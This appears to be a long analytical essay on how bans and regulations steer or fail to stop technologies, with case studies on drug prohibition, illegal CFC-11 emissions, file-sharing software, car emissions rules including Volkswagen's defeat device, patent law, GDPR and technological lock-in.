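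The argument is that hiding a banned drink adds a cost to every litre, which favours stronger drinks. Suppose that beer costs $1 a litre and that spirits, with eight times as much alcohol, cost $8. A drinker pays the same for the alcohol either way. If smuggling then adds $4 to every litre, beer costs $5 and spirits cost $12, or $1.50 for the amount of alcohol in a litre of beer. The same alcohol now costs more than three times as much in beer as in spirits. Alchian explained in a textbook he wrote with William Allen that, in general, a fixed charge on each unit makes the better grade of a product relatively cheaper.

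American drinkers switched from beer towards spirits during Prohibition (1920 to 1933). Fentanyl looks like a more extreme case, because it is about fifty times as strong as heroin and therefore easier to hide. US deaths involving fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids rose from about 3,000 in 2013 to more than 70,000 in 2022. In Estonia, fentanyl replaced heroin in the early 2000s after the Taliban's ban on opium poppies cut the heroin supply, and it dominated the market for more than a decade.

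Prohibition alone can't explain when and where fentanyl spread. Heroin had been illegal in the United States for decades when chemists first made fentanyl around 1960, and another half-century passed before fentanyl took over the illegal market. Most of western Europe also bans heroin but has seen much less fentanyl. Cheap chemical suppliers and online trade probably account for much of the difference. Potency can rise in legal markets too. In Washington State, which opened legal cannabis shops in 2014, concentrated extracts had reached about a fifth of sales by September 2016, and they contained more than three times as much of the active ingredient as ordinary cannabis. Legal markets do let governments cap or tax potency, and buyers can check it on the label.

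The claim that drug laws encourage new substances is better supported, at least when the laws list banned chemicals one by one. Listing a chemical makes it riskier to sell but does not cover its close relatives, which gives chemists a reason to make them. After Britain banned the stimulant mephedrone in April 2010, sellers were soon offering naphyrone, which the government banned in July. The European Union's drugs agency now monitors about a thousand new substances. Wider definitions seem to help. New variants of fentanyl became rarer after the United States temporarily banned the whole family in 2018 and China banned it in 2019. But nitazenes, an unrelated family of strong opioids, then began to appear in more countries.

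A ban can still reduce consumption. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that Americans' drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. They inferred this from figures such as deaths from liver disease and arrests for drunkenness, because nobody recorded illegal sales. A ban that reduces use can also increase deaths. If it halves the number of users but triples each remaining user's risk of death, deaths rise by half.

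### A banned gas returns

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make the bubbles in insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere it releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, required all countries to end CFC production by 2010, and rich countries had to stop sooner than developing ones. In 1990 the treaty's members set up a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026).

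CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years and spreads around the globe, so a few remote stations can measure how much the whole world emits. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it, but with production over, its concentration should have fallen faster as these sources ran down. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline had instead slowed, from 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012 to 1.0 between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Their simplest model implied that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from an earlier average of 54,000.

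Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have produced up to half of that apparent rise, but not all of it, because the gap in concentration between the northern hemisphere, where most emitters are, and the southern had widened by 50 percent. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall together with those of other industrial chemicals arriving from eastern Asia. For leaks from old products to explain the rise, the leak rate, as a share of the remaining stock, would have had to double within fifteen years. Montzka and colleagues thought this improbable and concluded that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

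*Blowing It* (2018), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), identified some of the users two months later. Eighteen Chinese foam companies in ten provinces had told its investigators that they used CFC-11. According to EIA, traders said that most of the industry used it, because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. The website Green Building Advisor reported that only 21 companies had answered the investigators' inquiries, and that some kept drums of a permitted chemical "just for show" when inspectors came. Companies willing to answer may not have been typical, so 18 out of 21 can't be used to estimate the share for the whole industry.

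In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China had already begun special inspections, and the science news service idw reports that the authorities made arrests, seized materials and demolished production facilities. Emissions then fell sharply. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the US agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks, gives these estimates in thousands of tonnes a year:

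| Period | World | Eastern China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Much of the uncertainty in the global totals comes from not knowing exactly how long CFC-11 lasts in the air. This affects every year's estimate in the same direction, so the changes between years are more certain than the totals. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimate that emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between those two years. The drop came before the pandemic slowed industry, and they thought it was probably caused by enforcement in China and elsewhere.

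The timing complicates that explanation a little. In eastern China, emissions of an ingredient of CFC-11 and of a gas that factories usually make alongside it began falling one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself. Some production therefore probably stopped in 2017 or early 2018, before the discovery made headlines. Scientists had been discussing the odd measurements at conferences since 2016, and China was closing many polluting factories at the time for other reasons.

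The inspectors also found little CFC-11. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors seized 29.9 tonnes, about 0.2 per cent of one year's extra emissions, and found the chemical in use at 10 of 1,172 firms. Producers may have shut down before anyone arrived, or the inspectors may have missed most of them. Liu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that there was less illegal production than others believe. They modelled how long buildings and appliances last and estimated that old products released 43,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 (range 26,000 to 56,000). The top of that range is close to the lower end of the atmospheric estimate. Old foam may well account for part of the rise, but it is hard to see why it would suddenly leak much less in 2019, or why emissions of the related chemicals would rise and fall as well.

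Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. Most of the gas probably went into foam that will leak for decades, so part of the damage is still to come. If production has stayed low, this will add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine in the atmosphere. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) could not establish whether all the unexpected emissions had ended, because there are too few monitoring stations. Encouragingly, *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that emissions of a related gas fell 72 per cent between 2016 and 2024.

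Detecting unreported emissions doesn't always end them, even under the same treaty. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), from the fluorocarbon industry body EFCTC, puts the gap between measured and reported emissions at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes in 2023, about the same as in 2022. The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. The exemption may do more harm than the illegal foam.

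### Why the outcomes differed

Several features of the technologies and their markets help explain why the authorities largely stopped illegal CFC-11 but never came close with drugs.

| | Machinery | Encryption | Drugs | CFC-11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Slow, needs skilled mechanics | Instant and free | Varies, often simple | Needs a chemical plant |
| Producers | Many, in countries that welcomed them | A few large firms and many volunteers | Very many | Unknown, probably small plants |
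| Visible from outside | Yes, but beyond British law | Hardly at all | Total use partly, sellers rarely | Yes, in the air |
| Demand | Strong | Growing quickly | Strong, often from addiction | A cheaper ingredient |
| Lawful substitute | Hand spinning, much dearer | Weak encryption | Only partial | Other foaming gases, somewhat dearer |

Four cases are too few to determine how much each feature contributed. Ease of copying clearly mattered for encryption, because one person with a copy of PGP could supply everyone else, and file-sharing programs later spread similarly. A downloadable AI model can also be copied this way, but a banned AI chip has to be physically smuggled, as spinning machines were.

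Visibility helps enforce a ban only if someone can trace the source and act on it. Scientists can estimate a city's cocaine use from its sewage, but the estimate doesn't identify the sellers. With CFC-11, the measurements pointed to two provinces whose government had promised to end production and had the power to do so. Pawtucket's mills were easy to see, but they lay outside British jurisdiction.

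The demand for CFC-11 was also unusually weak. Builders wanted insulation and didn't care which gas had made the bubbles, so foam makers who broke the law gained only a price advantage. This fits Barnett and colleagues' view that governments can restrict a technology when substitutes work about as well. But the WMO notes that the treaty's controls stimulated the development of replacement chemicals. As with the solar subsidies Drago described, policy had helped create the substitute that made restriction feasible.

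### From some evasion to no effect

A ban can reduce the use of a technology even when evasion is widespread. Under a total ban, everyone who still uses the technology is breaking the law. If a hundred people would have used it without the ban and thirty use it anyway, all thirty are evaders, but the ban has removed seventy users. Evaders also attract attention from police and journalists, while people who quietly gave up the technology do not. To measure the effect of a law, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

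World emissions of CFC-11 peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so the unexpected rise of 13,000 tonnes was less than 4 per cent of the peak. The size of the ozone hole can also be misleading. In September 2026 the hole was the largest in a decade, covering 10.5 million square miles, because of unusual weather high above Antarctica. The ozone scientist Paul Newman estimates in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

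Whether the US encryption controls failed depends on their purpose. They could not keep strong encryption from a foreign intelligence service once a single copy of a good program had left the country, but they kept most foreign internet traffic easy to read for years after PGP spread abroad.

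## Rules that change the design of what survives

For years, the American export rules determined which kind of browser most foreigners used, though they did not eliminate strong encryption. This is an example of steering, which means changing how technologies are designed or used, or the order in which they arrive, without stopping the general capability. A prohibition aims to eliminate a technology, so we can judge it by how many people still use the technology. To judge steering, we have to compare the design that became common with the one that would have become common without the rule.

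A law can steer technology by prohibiting part of it, as the European Union did with household lighting when it prohibited a type of light bulb. Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim, that no law can hold back a technology with an overwhelming advantage, leaves open which version of the technology wins. Their bold claim is that people will develop the same technologies in roughly the same way whatever they choose. Lasting differences in design that follow differences in law would count against the bold claim.

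### Napster and its successors

People who dislike a law can try to change it or avoid it. Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, compares programmers who write software that gets around a law to tax lawyers. Both look for gaps between what a law is meant to cover and what it covers in practice, then reshape people's behaviour to fit those gaps. Changing a law takes organisation, because everyone benefits from a repeal whether or not they helped bring it about. People can avoid a law without organising, because each person keeps the benefit of their own effort, as a driver does by buying a radar detector. Avoidance therefore suits large, scattered groups such as music listeners.

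Copyright law had a gap of this kind. Large-scale copying had always required a printing press, a record factory or a chain of shops, so copyright owners sued the businesses that ran these and ignored people who taped records at home. If home users could copy directly from one another in large numbers, the owners would have to pursue millions of individuals. In a 2000 survey that Wu cites, 78 per cent of people who downloaded music did not consider it stealing.

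The earliest music websites kept songs on their own computers, which made them easy to sue. Napster, which appeared in June 1999, left the songs on its users' computers and kept only a central index of who had what. A user searched the index and copied the song directly from another user. The index made searching quick even with tens of millions of users. Analysts estimated that by February 2001 users were trading nearly three billion songs a month.

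The index also led to Napster's defeat in court. In 1984 the US Supreme Court had protected the makers of video recorders, because recorders have substantial lawful uses and their makers can't control what buyers do with them. Napster claimed the same protection when record companies sued, but a federal appeals court refused it in 2001, largely because Napster could block users who supplied infringing files. Napster shut down its service that July and went bankrupt the following year.

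Gnutella, which two programmers at a subsidiary of AOL released in March 2000, had no index and no centre. Each computer passed a search request on to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs. Nobody could block anyone, so nobody was in Napster's legal position. But the design was wasteful. If a computer sends a request to four neighbours, each recipient forwards it to three more, and the request travels seven steps, one search produces

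4 × (1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁶) = 4,372

messages, whereas Napster needed only a query to its index. In July 2000 a judge ordered Napster to stop the trading of copyrighted songs, and thousands of its users tried to move to Gnutella. The network crashed and was unusable for more than a month. It also had many freeloaders. Researchers at Xerox found that almost 70 per cent of Gnutella users shared no files, while the top 1 per cent of computers supplied nearly half of all responses. A central operator could have dealt with both problems, but only by taking on the kind of control that had made Napster liable.

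The next design, FastTrack, was a compromise. In this system, which was behind the program KaZaA, computers with fast connections handled searches for the slower ones around them. This restored some of the efficiency of a central index without a company having to host one. By late 2001 FastTrack had two to four million users online at any time. KaZaA's owners also incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific state that then had no copyright law.

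Record and film companies sued KaZaA, Grokster and the maker of Morpheus, all of which used FastTrack. In April 2003 a federal judge ruled for Grokster and the maker of Morpheus. He found that if either company closed and switched off its computers, users could go on sharing files with little or no interruption. The redesign had worked in court, although Wu doubted the ruling would survive an appeal.

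BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, split the work further. It breaks a file into pieces, and people downloading the file exchange the pieces they already have. The program favours users who upload to others, which reduces freeloading. The original version had no search function, so users found files through independent websites. Those sites became the main legal targets, and in 2009 a Swedish court convicted four men involved in the best known of them, the Pirate Bay.

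In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Grokster ruling. It held that a company that distributes a product to promote infringement is liable for the infringement that results, and it cited the defendants' efforts to attract former Napster users as evidence of that aim. Grokster closed within months, but the programs already on people's computers kept working, and other people could write new ones. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, judged that Grokster's defeat had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. He expected regulators to turn to software makers instead, perhaps by requiring them to keep the ability to alter or recall programs after users had installed them.

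The lawsuits failed to stop unlicensed copying, but they put strong selective pressure on the design of file-sharing programs. Wu counted about 58 such programs released between 1999 and 2002, of which only four or five had lasting significance. Engineers who cared only about speed and ease of use would have had little reason to give up a central index.

Wu warned against generalising from file sharing. File-sharing programs exploited two weaknesses particular to copyright: its reliance on suing intermediaries and the public's tolerance of home copying. They also depended on other people obeying the law, because payments from less technically minded listeners helped fund the new songs that downloaders enjoyed.

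### What licensed services look like

Napster's users wanted almost any song within seconds at home, which is now an ordinary commercial product. Apple opened its iTunes Store in 2003 and sold songs for 99 cents each. Spotify launched in Europe in 2008 with licences from the record companies, which also took shares in it. By 2024 streaming brought in about 69 per cent of the world's recorded-music revenue, according to IFPI, the industry's trade body.

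Spotify's history helps separate legal reasons for a design from technical ones. In its early years, its desktop program also fetched songs from other users' computers to save bandwidth. Spotify dropped this method once servers and bandwidth became cheap enough, and by 2014 it was sending everything from central computers. Because Spotify was licensed, it could choose the design that suited it, including the central one that the courts had made too dangerous for Napster.

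Copyright law determined who could offer music streaming and who got paid for it, although faster connections and smartphones would have made streaming attractive under any rules. No service could lawfully carry the most popular songs without the major record companies' consent, and the companies used this power to obtain most of the revenue. In China, where demand was similar but enforcement was weak in the 2000s, the search company Baidu became a leading source of free music by linking to unlicensed copies. In 2015 the Chinese government ordered streaming services to remove unlicensed songs. They took down more than two million, and licensed services have dominated the market since.

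In *Copyright and the architecture of digital delivery*, the legal scholar Dan Burk describes how engineers alter their designs either to avoid copyright law or to accommodate it. He finds the same "inventing around" legal boundaries in streaming, digital lockers and cloud services. Some of the resulting designs make no sense as engineering. The American cable company Cablevision built a system that recorded television programmes on its own computers and kept a separate copy for every customer who wanted one. A single shared copy would have needed far less storage, but separate copies helped persuade an appeals court in 2008 that the customers were doing the copying.

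Aereo, a start-up that sent broadcast television over the internet, assigned each viewer an antenna the size of a small coin, although one large antenna could have served everybody. Using thousands of tiny antennas was the best design only while lawyers thought it might be legal. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Aereo was infringing copyright despite the separate antennas, and the company filed for bankruptcy that year.

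### Forcing carmakers to clean their exhaust

Copyright owners changed a technology's design by accident while trying to stop one use of it, but legislators can also change a design deliberately. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from the 1975 model year, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides from 1976. No carmaker had equipment ready for mass production that could meet these limits. Lawyers call such a rule technology-forcing because it requires a result that existing technology cannot achieve.

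A manufacturer could not sell a model without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and each car sold in violation could bring a fine of up to $10,000, more than most cars cost. But the penalty was so severe that the government could hardly use it against the whole industry, since closing Detroit's assembly lines would have put hundreds of thousands of people out of work. The carmakers knew this and asked for more time. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused in 1972, but an appeals court told him to reconsider, and in 1973 he granted a one-year delay with weaker interim limits.

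Even the interim limits were strict enough to change the design of cars. Most American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, a device with an inner coating of platinum or similar metals that speeds up the reactions turning carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, so the EPA also required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974, which changed what refineries made.

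The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited car emissions but let manufacturers choose how to meet the limits. Honda met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, using an engine that burned a lean mixture of fuel and air more completely. Converters prevailed later, as the limits on nitrogen oxides tightened. A newer type could remove carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, but only if the engine received almost exactly the right proportions of fuel and air, so carmakers added oxygen sensors and electronic controls. Congress postponed and weakened the nitrogen oxide target, and the full cuts in the other two pollutants arrived only around 1980.

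Western Europe's experience suggests that carmakers would not have fitted catalytic converters to most cars without strict emissions limits. Many of the companies that sold cars in America also sold them in Western Europe, where the rules were looser. Most new petrol cars there had no converter until the early 1990s, when stricter limits for the whole European Community took effect. For more than fifteen years, a European manufacturer might fit a converter to the cars it sent to America and leave it off those it sold at home. Buyers had little reason to pay for a converter because nearly all of the benefit goes to other people who breathe the air, so competition alone gave carmakers little reason to install one.

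The case is strong evidence that law can determine the dominant design, at least where the forbidden alternative offers only a modest saving. It does not show that a technology-forcing rule can produce whatever a legislature asks for. Chemists had been working on converters since the 1950s, so Congress was speeding up a promising line of research. A similar 1975 deadline for a zero-emission car would probably have failed because no battery was good enough.

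### Passing the test

Under a rule like this, the designs that pass the official test survive, and these are not always the ones that pollute least. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example. In the US test, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers had trouble meeting the nitrogen oxide limit without using more fuel, wearing out parts or adding a bulky tank of cleaning fluid. So they used the software that Hendrycks cites, known as a defeat device. It recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and turned down the pollution controls the rest of the time.

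Volkswagen sold these cars in the United States from 2008 to 2015. The EPA found that they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including nearly 600,000 in the United States.

Regulators could have kept running their test for years without detecting the deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars while driving them. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The university published the results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. Fines, settlements and repairs have since cost the company more than €30 billion.

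The authorities approved every Volkswagen model before it went on sale, a method that works well in aviation, but a manufacturer could make a car behave differently in the test than on the road. A carmaker that cheated could offer a cheaper or more economical diesel than an honest rival, and buyers couldn't tell which carmaker had cheated.

The problem extended beyond one company's fraud. In 2014 the same research group tested 15 modern diesel cars, most of them European models, and found that on the road they emitted on average about seven times Europe's nitrogen oxide limit. Some manufacturers used a rule that allowed them to reduce pollution controls to protect the engine, even in ordinary cool weather. European courts later rejected much of this practice. Since 2017 new models in the European Union have also had to pass a test on public roads, which is harder to recognise and prepare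 for than a laboratory test.

### Patents and the direction of invention

Single cases show how rules steer technology, but not how often or how strongly. Statistical studies can estimate the size of an effect if there is a group to compare with the regulated one. Patent law suits such studies because it is meant to influence invention, and because some European countries had no patents in the nineteenth century and can be compared with those that did.

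Patent counts can't be used to compare innovation in countries with and without patent laws. Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, instead counted exhibits at two world fairs, at London's Crystal Palace in 1851 and in Philadelphia in 1876. Committees in each country chose exhibits for novelty and usefulness, whether or not they were patented. The working paper covers 32,952 exhibits, and the published version, Moser (2005), uses close to 15,000. Switzerland had no patent law at the time of either fair. Moser also treats Denmark, which had only rudimentary protection, as patentless in 1851, and the Netherlands, which abolished patents in 1869, as patentless in 1876.

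Countries without patents still produced plenty of inventions, but in different fields. In 1851 Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants, more than any other northern European country in the study except Belgium and Britain, the host. Scientific instruments, including watches, made up 27 per cent of Swiss exhibits and 23 per cent of Danish ones, compared with 8 per cent of British ones. The patentless countries showed relatively little machinery.

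Moser explains the pattern by how easily rivals could copy an invention. A patent protects an inventor for a fixed number of years but requires disclosure, while a secret lasts until somebody works it out. Suppose that an invention loses a tenth of its value each year as better ones appear. A 14-year patent is then worth

(1 − 0.9^14)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 7.7

times the first year's profit. If a secret has a chance *s* of surviving each year, secrecy is worth 1/(1 − 0.9*s*) times that profit. For a watch spring that rivals can hardly ever copy (*s* = 0.99), secrecy is worth 9.2, so the watchmaker wouldn't want a patent even if one were available. For a machine that rivals can take apart (*s* = 0.8), secrecy is worth only 3.6. Abolishing patents costs the watchmaker nothing and the machine builder more than half of the reward, so ambitious inventors have a reason to move from machines to watches.

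Other evidence from the fairs fits this account. Inventors had patented nearly 40 per cent of the manufacturing machinery that Britain exhibited in 1851, but less than 10 per cent of its scientific instruments and food products. German officials reported that twelve experts had failed to reconstruct one Swiss inventor's watch springs.

The Dutch abolition of patents is the nearest thing to an experiment, since a free-trade party carried it out for political reasons. Food processing, another field in which secrecy worked well, rose from 11 per cent of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to between 33 and 37 per cent in 1876 (the working paper gives several figures). A French chemist who relied on his French patent explained his method for making margarine to two Dutch firms, which could use it in the Netherlands without paying him. One of the firms later kept its own improvements secret so well that the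 other had not worked them out by 1905.

Abolishing patents probably caused only part of the Dutch shift toward food. In countries with patents, the estimated share of food among exhibits also rose, from about 4 per cent to nearly 16. If the Dutch share would have followed the same trend with patents in place, about 12 points of its 22- to 26-point rise would have happened anyway.

The main objection is that the study covers thousands of exhibits but very few countries without patents, all of them small. Switzerland might have specialised in watches because of an old craft tradition, and neither Switzerland nor Denmark had much coal or iron for heavy machinery. Moser replies that Paris and London led watchmaking until the early nineteenth century, and that leaving out mining and metals did not change the other results. These replies help, but two or three countries are too few to rule out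 every other explanation. The finding on the number of inventions is weaker still, because small countries differ from large ones in many ways that affect how much they send to a fair.

Patents also mattered to only a minority of inventors. Moser (2012) found that 89 per cent of British exhibits in 1851 had no patent, and that the decision to patent depended much more on the industry than on whether British or American law applied. Patent law may therefore have strongly influenced the direction of invention in machinery but had hardly any effect on it in many other fields.

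### Apps after the European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Legislators wanted apps to collect less data, but the law may also have reduced the number of apps.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019, checking every quarter which were still available and which were new. They often discovered an app some months after its launch, which could make entry seem to fall at the end of the period, so they compared apps that they had found at the same age.

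About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the launch rate of new ones fell by 47.2 per cent. Apps also became less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as launches did. Developers evidently couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the missing ones probably included many that people would have liked. Using a model of users' choices, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law will eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by 32 per cent, before counting any gain in privacy.

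Kollnig and Binns (2022), two computer scientists at Oxford, object in *Response* that the study has no control group and overlooks Google's own removal of outdated apps at the same time. Google announced minimum technical standards for apps in December 2017, and in 2018, ten years after its store opened, it began its first large removal of outdated ones. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March, nearly two months before the privacy law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no comparable drop in 2018. Kollnig and Binns also note that Europe produced less than 18 per cent of Google Play's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law wiped out a third of the world's Android apps.

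This objection seriously weakens the finding on disappearances. It weakens the finding on launches less, because Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. However, Apple had begun rejecting apps built from templates in 2017, which was a separate reason for launches to fall there.

A survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may miss those whom the law drove out. Even so, it makes a real but smaller effect more plausible than the loss of a third of all apps. A better estimate would require Google's records of which apps it removed and why.

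The effects of a law as broad as the GDPR are hard to measure because it is hard to find a control group. The law applies to any company that handles the data of people in the European Union, wherever the company is, so there are few unaffected apps to compare.

### French firms that stop at 49 employees

Labour law can affect invention even when its rules are not about technology. In France, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a more complex procedure for large redundancies, among other duties. Many French firms therefore reported 49 employees, and comparatively few reported 50 or slightly more.

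*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, uses tax and patent data on French firms, mainly from the mid-1990s to 2007, to compare firms just below the 50-employee threshold with smaller and larger ones. The share of firms that patented generally rose with size but dipped just below the threshold. When demand grew in their export markets, firms usually patented more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

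The effect depended on the kind of invention. Suppose crossing the 50-worker threshold costs a firm €100,000 a year. A small improvement that would bring in €60,000 but take the firm over the threshold by requiring two more workers is no longer worth making. A breakthrough that would bring in €2 million is still worth making, because the extra cost hardly matters once a firm grows far beyond 50 workers. In the French data, the decline was in minor inventions, with little sign of a fall in the patents that later inventors cited most.

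The economists then used a model to estimate that, across the whole economy, the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits and reduced total innovation by a little over 5 per cent. These figures are less certain than the dip at 49 employees because they depend on assumptions about how firms of every size grow and compete. Patent counts also leave out inventions that firms keep secret, and a works council may bring benefits that patents don't measure.

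Research by Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues suggests that many French firms under-report their staff to stay below the threshold. If so, some firms that appear to have stopped growing at 49 employees simply hid a few, and the labour rules held back less growth than the records imply.

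## Whether a delay can change the final outcome

A ban on a technology can change the final outcome if people use a rival while the ban lasts and their use makes the rival cheaper or more useful. If the rival improves enough, people may stay with it after the ban ends. Economists call this lock-in, in which an early choice persists because each adoption makes the next one more attractive. Barnett and colleagues hold that bans "only delay the inevitable", and this is true of some technologies, which come back much as they were once the ban ends.

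### How an early lead becomes permanent

The best-known model of lock-in is by the economist W. Brian Arthur. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studied increasing returns, in which a technology improves as more people adopt it. In many industries, growth instead makes further growth harder. The best sites for hydroelectric dams are used first, for example, so each new dam tends to cost more than the last. Under increasing returns, makers learn from experience and users gain from sharing a standard. In an example from *Path Dependence*, a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one.

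In the model, people arrive one at a time in random order, choose technology A or technology B, and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. At first each person takes their favourite, so the lead moves back and forth at random. But if A gets far enough ahead, the extra value from its lead outweighs the preference for B, and everyone who arrives after that chooses A.

Suppose that people who prefer B switch to A once A leads by 20 adopters, and people who prefer A switch to B once B leads by 30. A's chance of winning is then 30/(20 + 30), or 60 per cent. If a short ban on A gives B the first ten adopters, A's chance falls to (30 − 10)/50, or 40 per cent, so B becomes the likely winner even though the ban ended before either technology had won.

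*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) sets out an earlier version of the model in more detail and also covers technologies whose value stays constant or falls as they spread. Early accidents average out for these technologies, so the market ends up in much the same place whatever happened at the start. The determinist argument fits them well. Arthur also noted that lock-in may never happen under increasing returns if the improvements run out early, and both technologies can then share the market.

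### How long a ban has to last

A simpler version, in which everyone has the same preferences, shows what a ban has to achieve. Suppose that design A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each person who already uses it, and design B is worth 8 plus 0.1 for each of its users. Each newcomer chooses whichever is worth more at the time. Without a ban, the first newcomer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B.

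Now suppose a ban on A makes the first 30 newcomers take B. When the ban ends, B is worth 8 + 3 = 11 and A is still worth 10. The next newcomer chooses B, and so does everyone after that. If the ban covers fewer than 20 newcomers, A is still worth more when it ends, and the ban has only delayed A. In general, B needs a lead of more than

(A's basic advantage)/(gain in value per adopter)

users, which here is 2/0.1 = 20. If A's basic advantage is 10 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 100.

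| A's basic value | Newcomers covered by the ban | Value of A when the ban ends | Value of B when the ban ends | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | A |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 11 | B |
| 18 | 30 | 18 | 11 | A |
| 18 | 110 | 18 | 19 | B |

If neither design gains value as more people adopt it, A is still worth 10 and B is still worth 8 however long A is banned. Everyone then chooses A as soon as the law allows it, so the ban only delays its adoption.

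The threshold is a number of adopters rather than a number of years. A two-year ban during a boom may decide the outcome, while a ban that lasts a decade may change nothing if hardly anyone is buying either design. Each person who evades the ban counts double, because they add a user to A and take one away from B. If 6 of the 30 newcomers break the ban, A is worth 10.6 at the end and B is worth 10.4, so A still wins.

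A ban can also lock in the worse design. After the 30-person ban, every later user gets 2 less from B than they would have got from A without the ban. That loss may be justified if A harms other people, but it is permanent even though the ban is temporary.

### Reactors designed for ships

The economist Robin Cowan applied Arthur's idea to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and sustain the chain reaction. In the early 1950s engineers were also working on reactors that used gas or heavy water, and nobody knew which kind would produce the cheapest electricity.

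Cowan argues that light-water reactors owed their lead to choices made before there was a market. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and its first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea with a light-water reactor in 1955. The government also wanted a civilian power station quickly because it was competing with the Soviet Union. The fastest way to get one was for the team under Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the navy's reactors, to adapt a design for an aircraft carrier. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, work began at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, within months, and the plant was running less than four years later.

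The American government then helped the design spread by offering European utilities loans and enriched uranium for light-water plants. In the mid-1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold plants at fixed prices that turned out to be below cost. Every new plant gave the builders more experience. In 1969, France abandoned its own gas-cooled design in favor of light water.

The navy played the same role as the ban in the worked example, although no law had banned the other reactors. It gave one design its first adopters for reasons that had little to do with the price of electricity.

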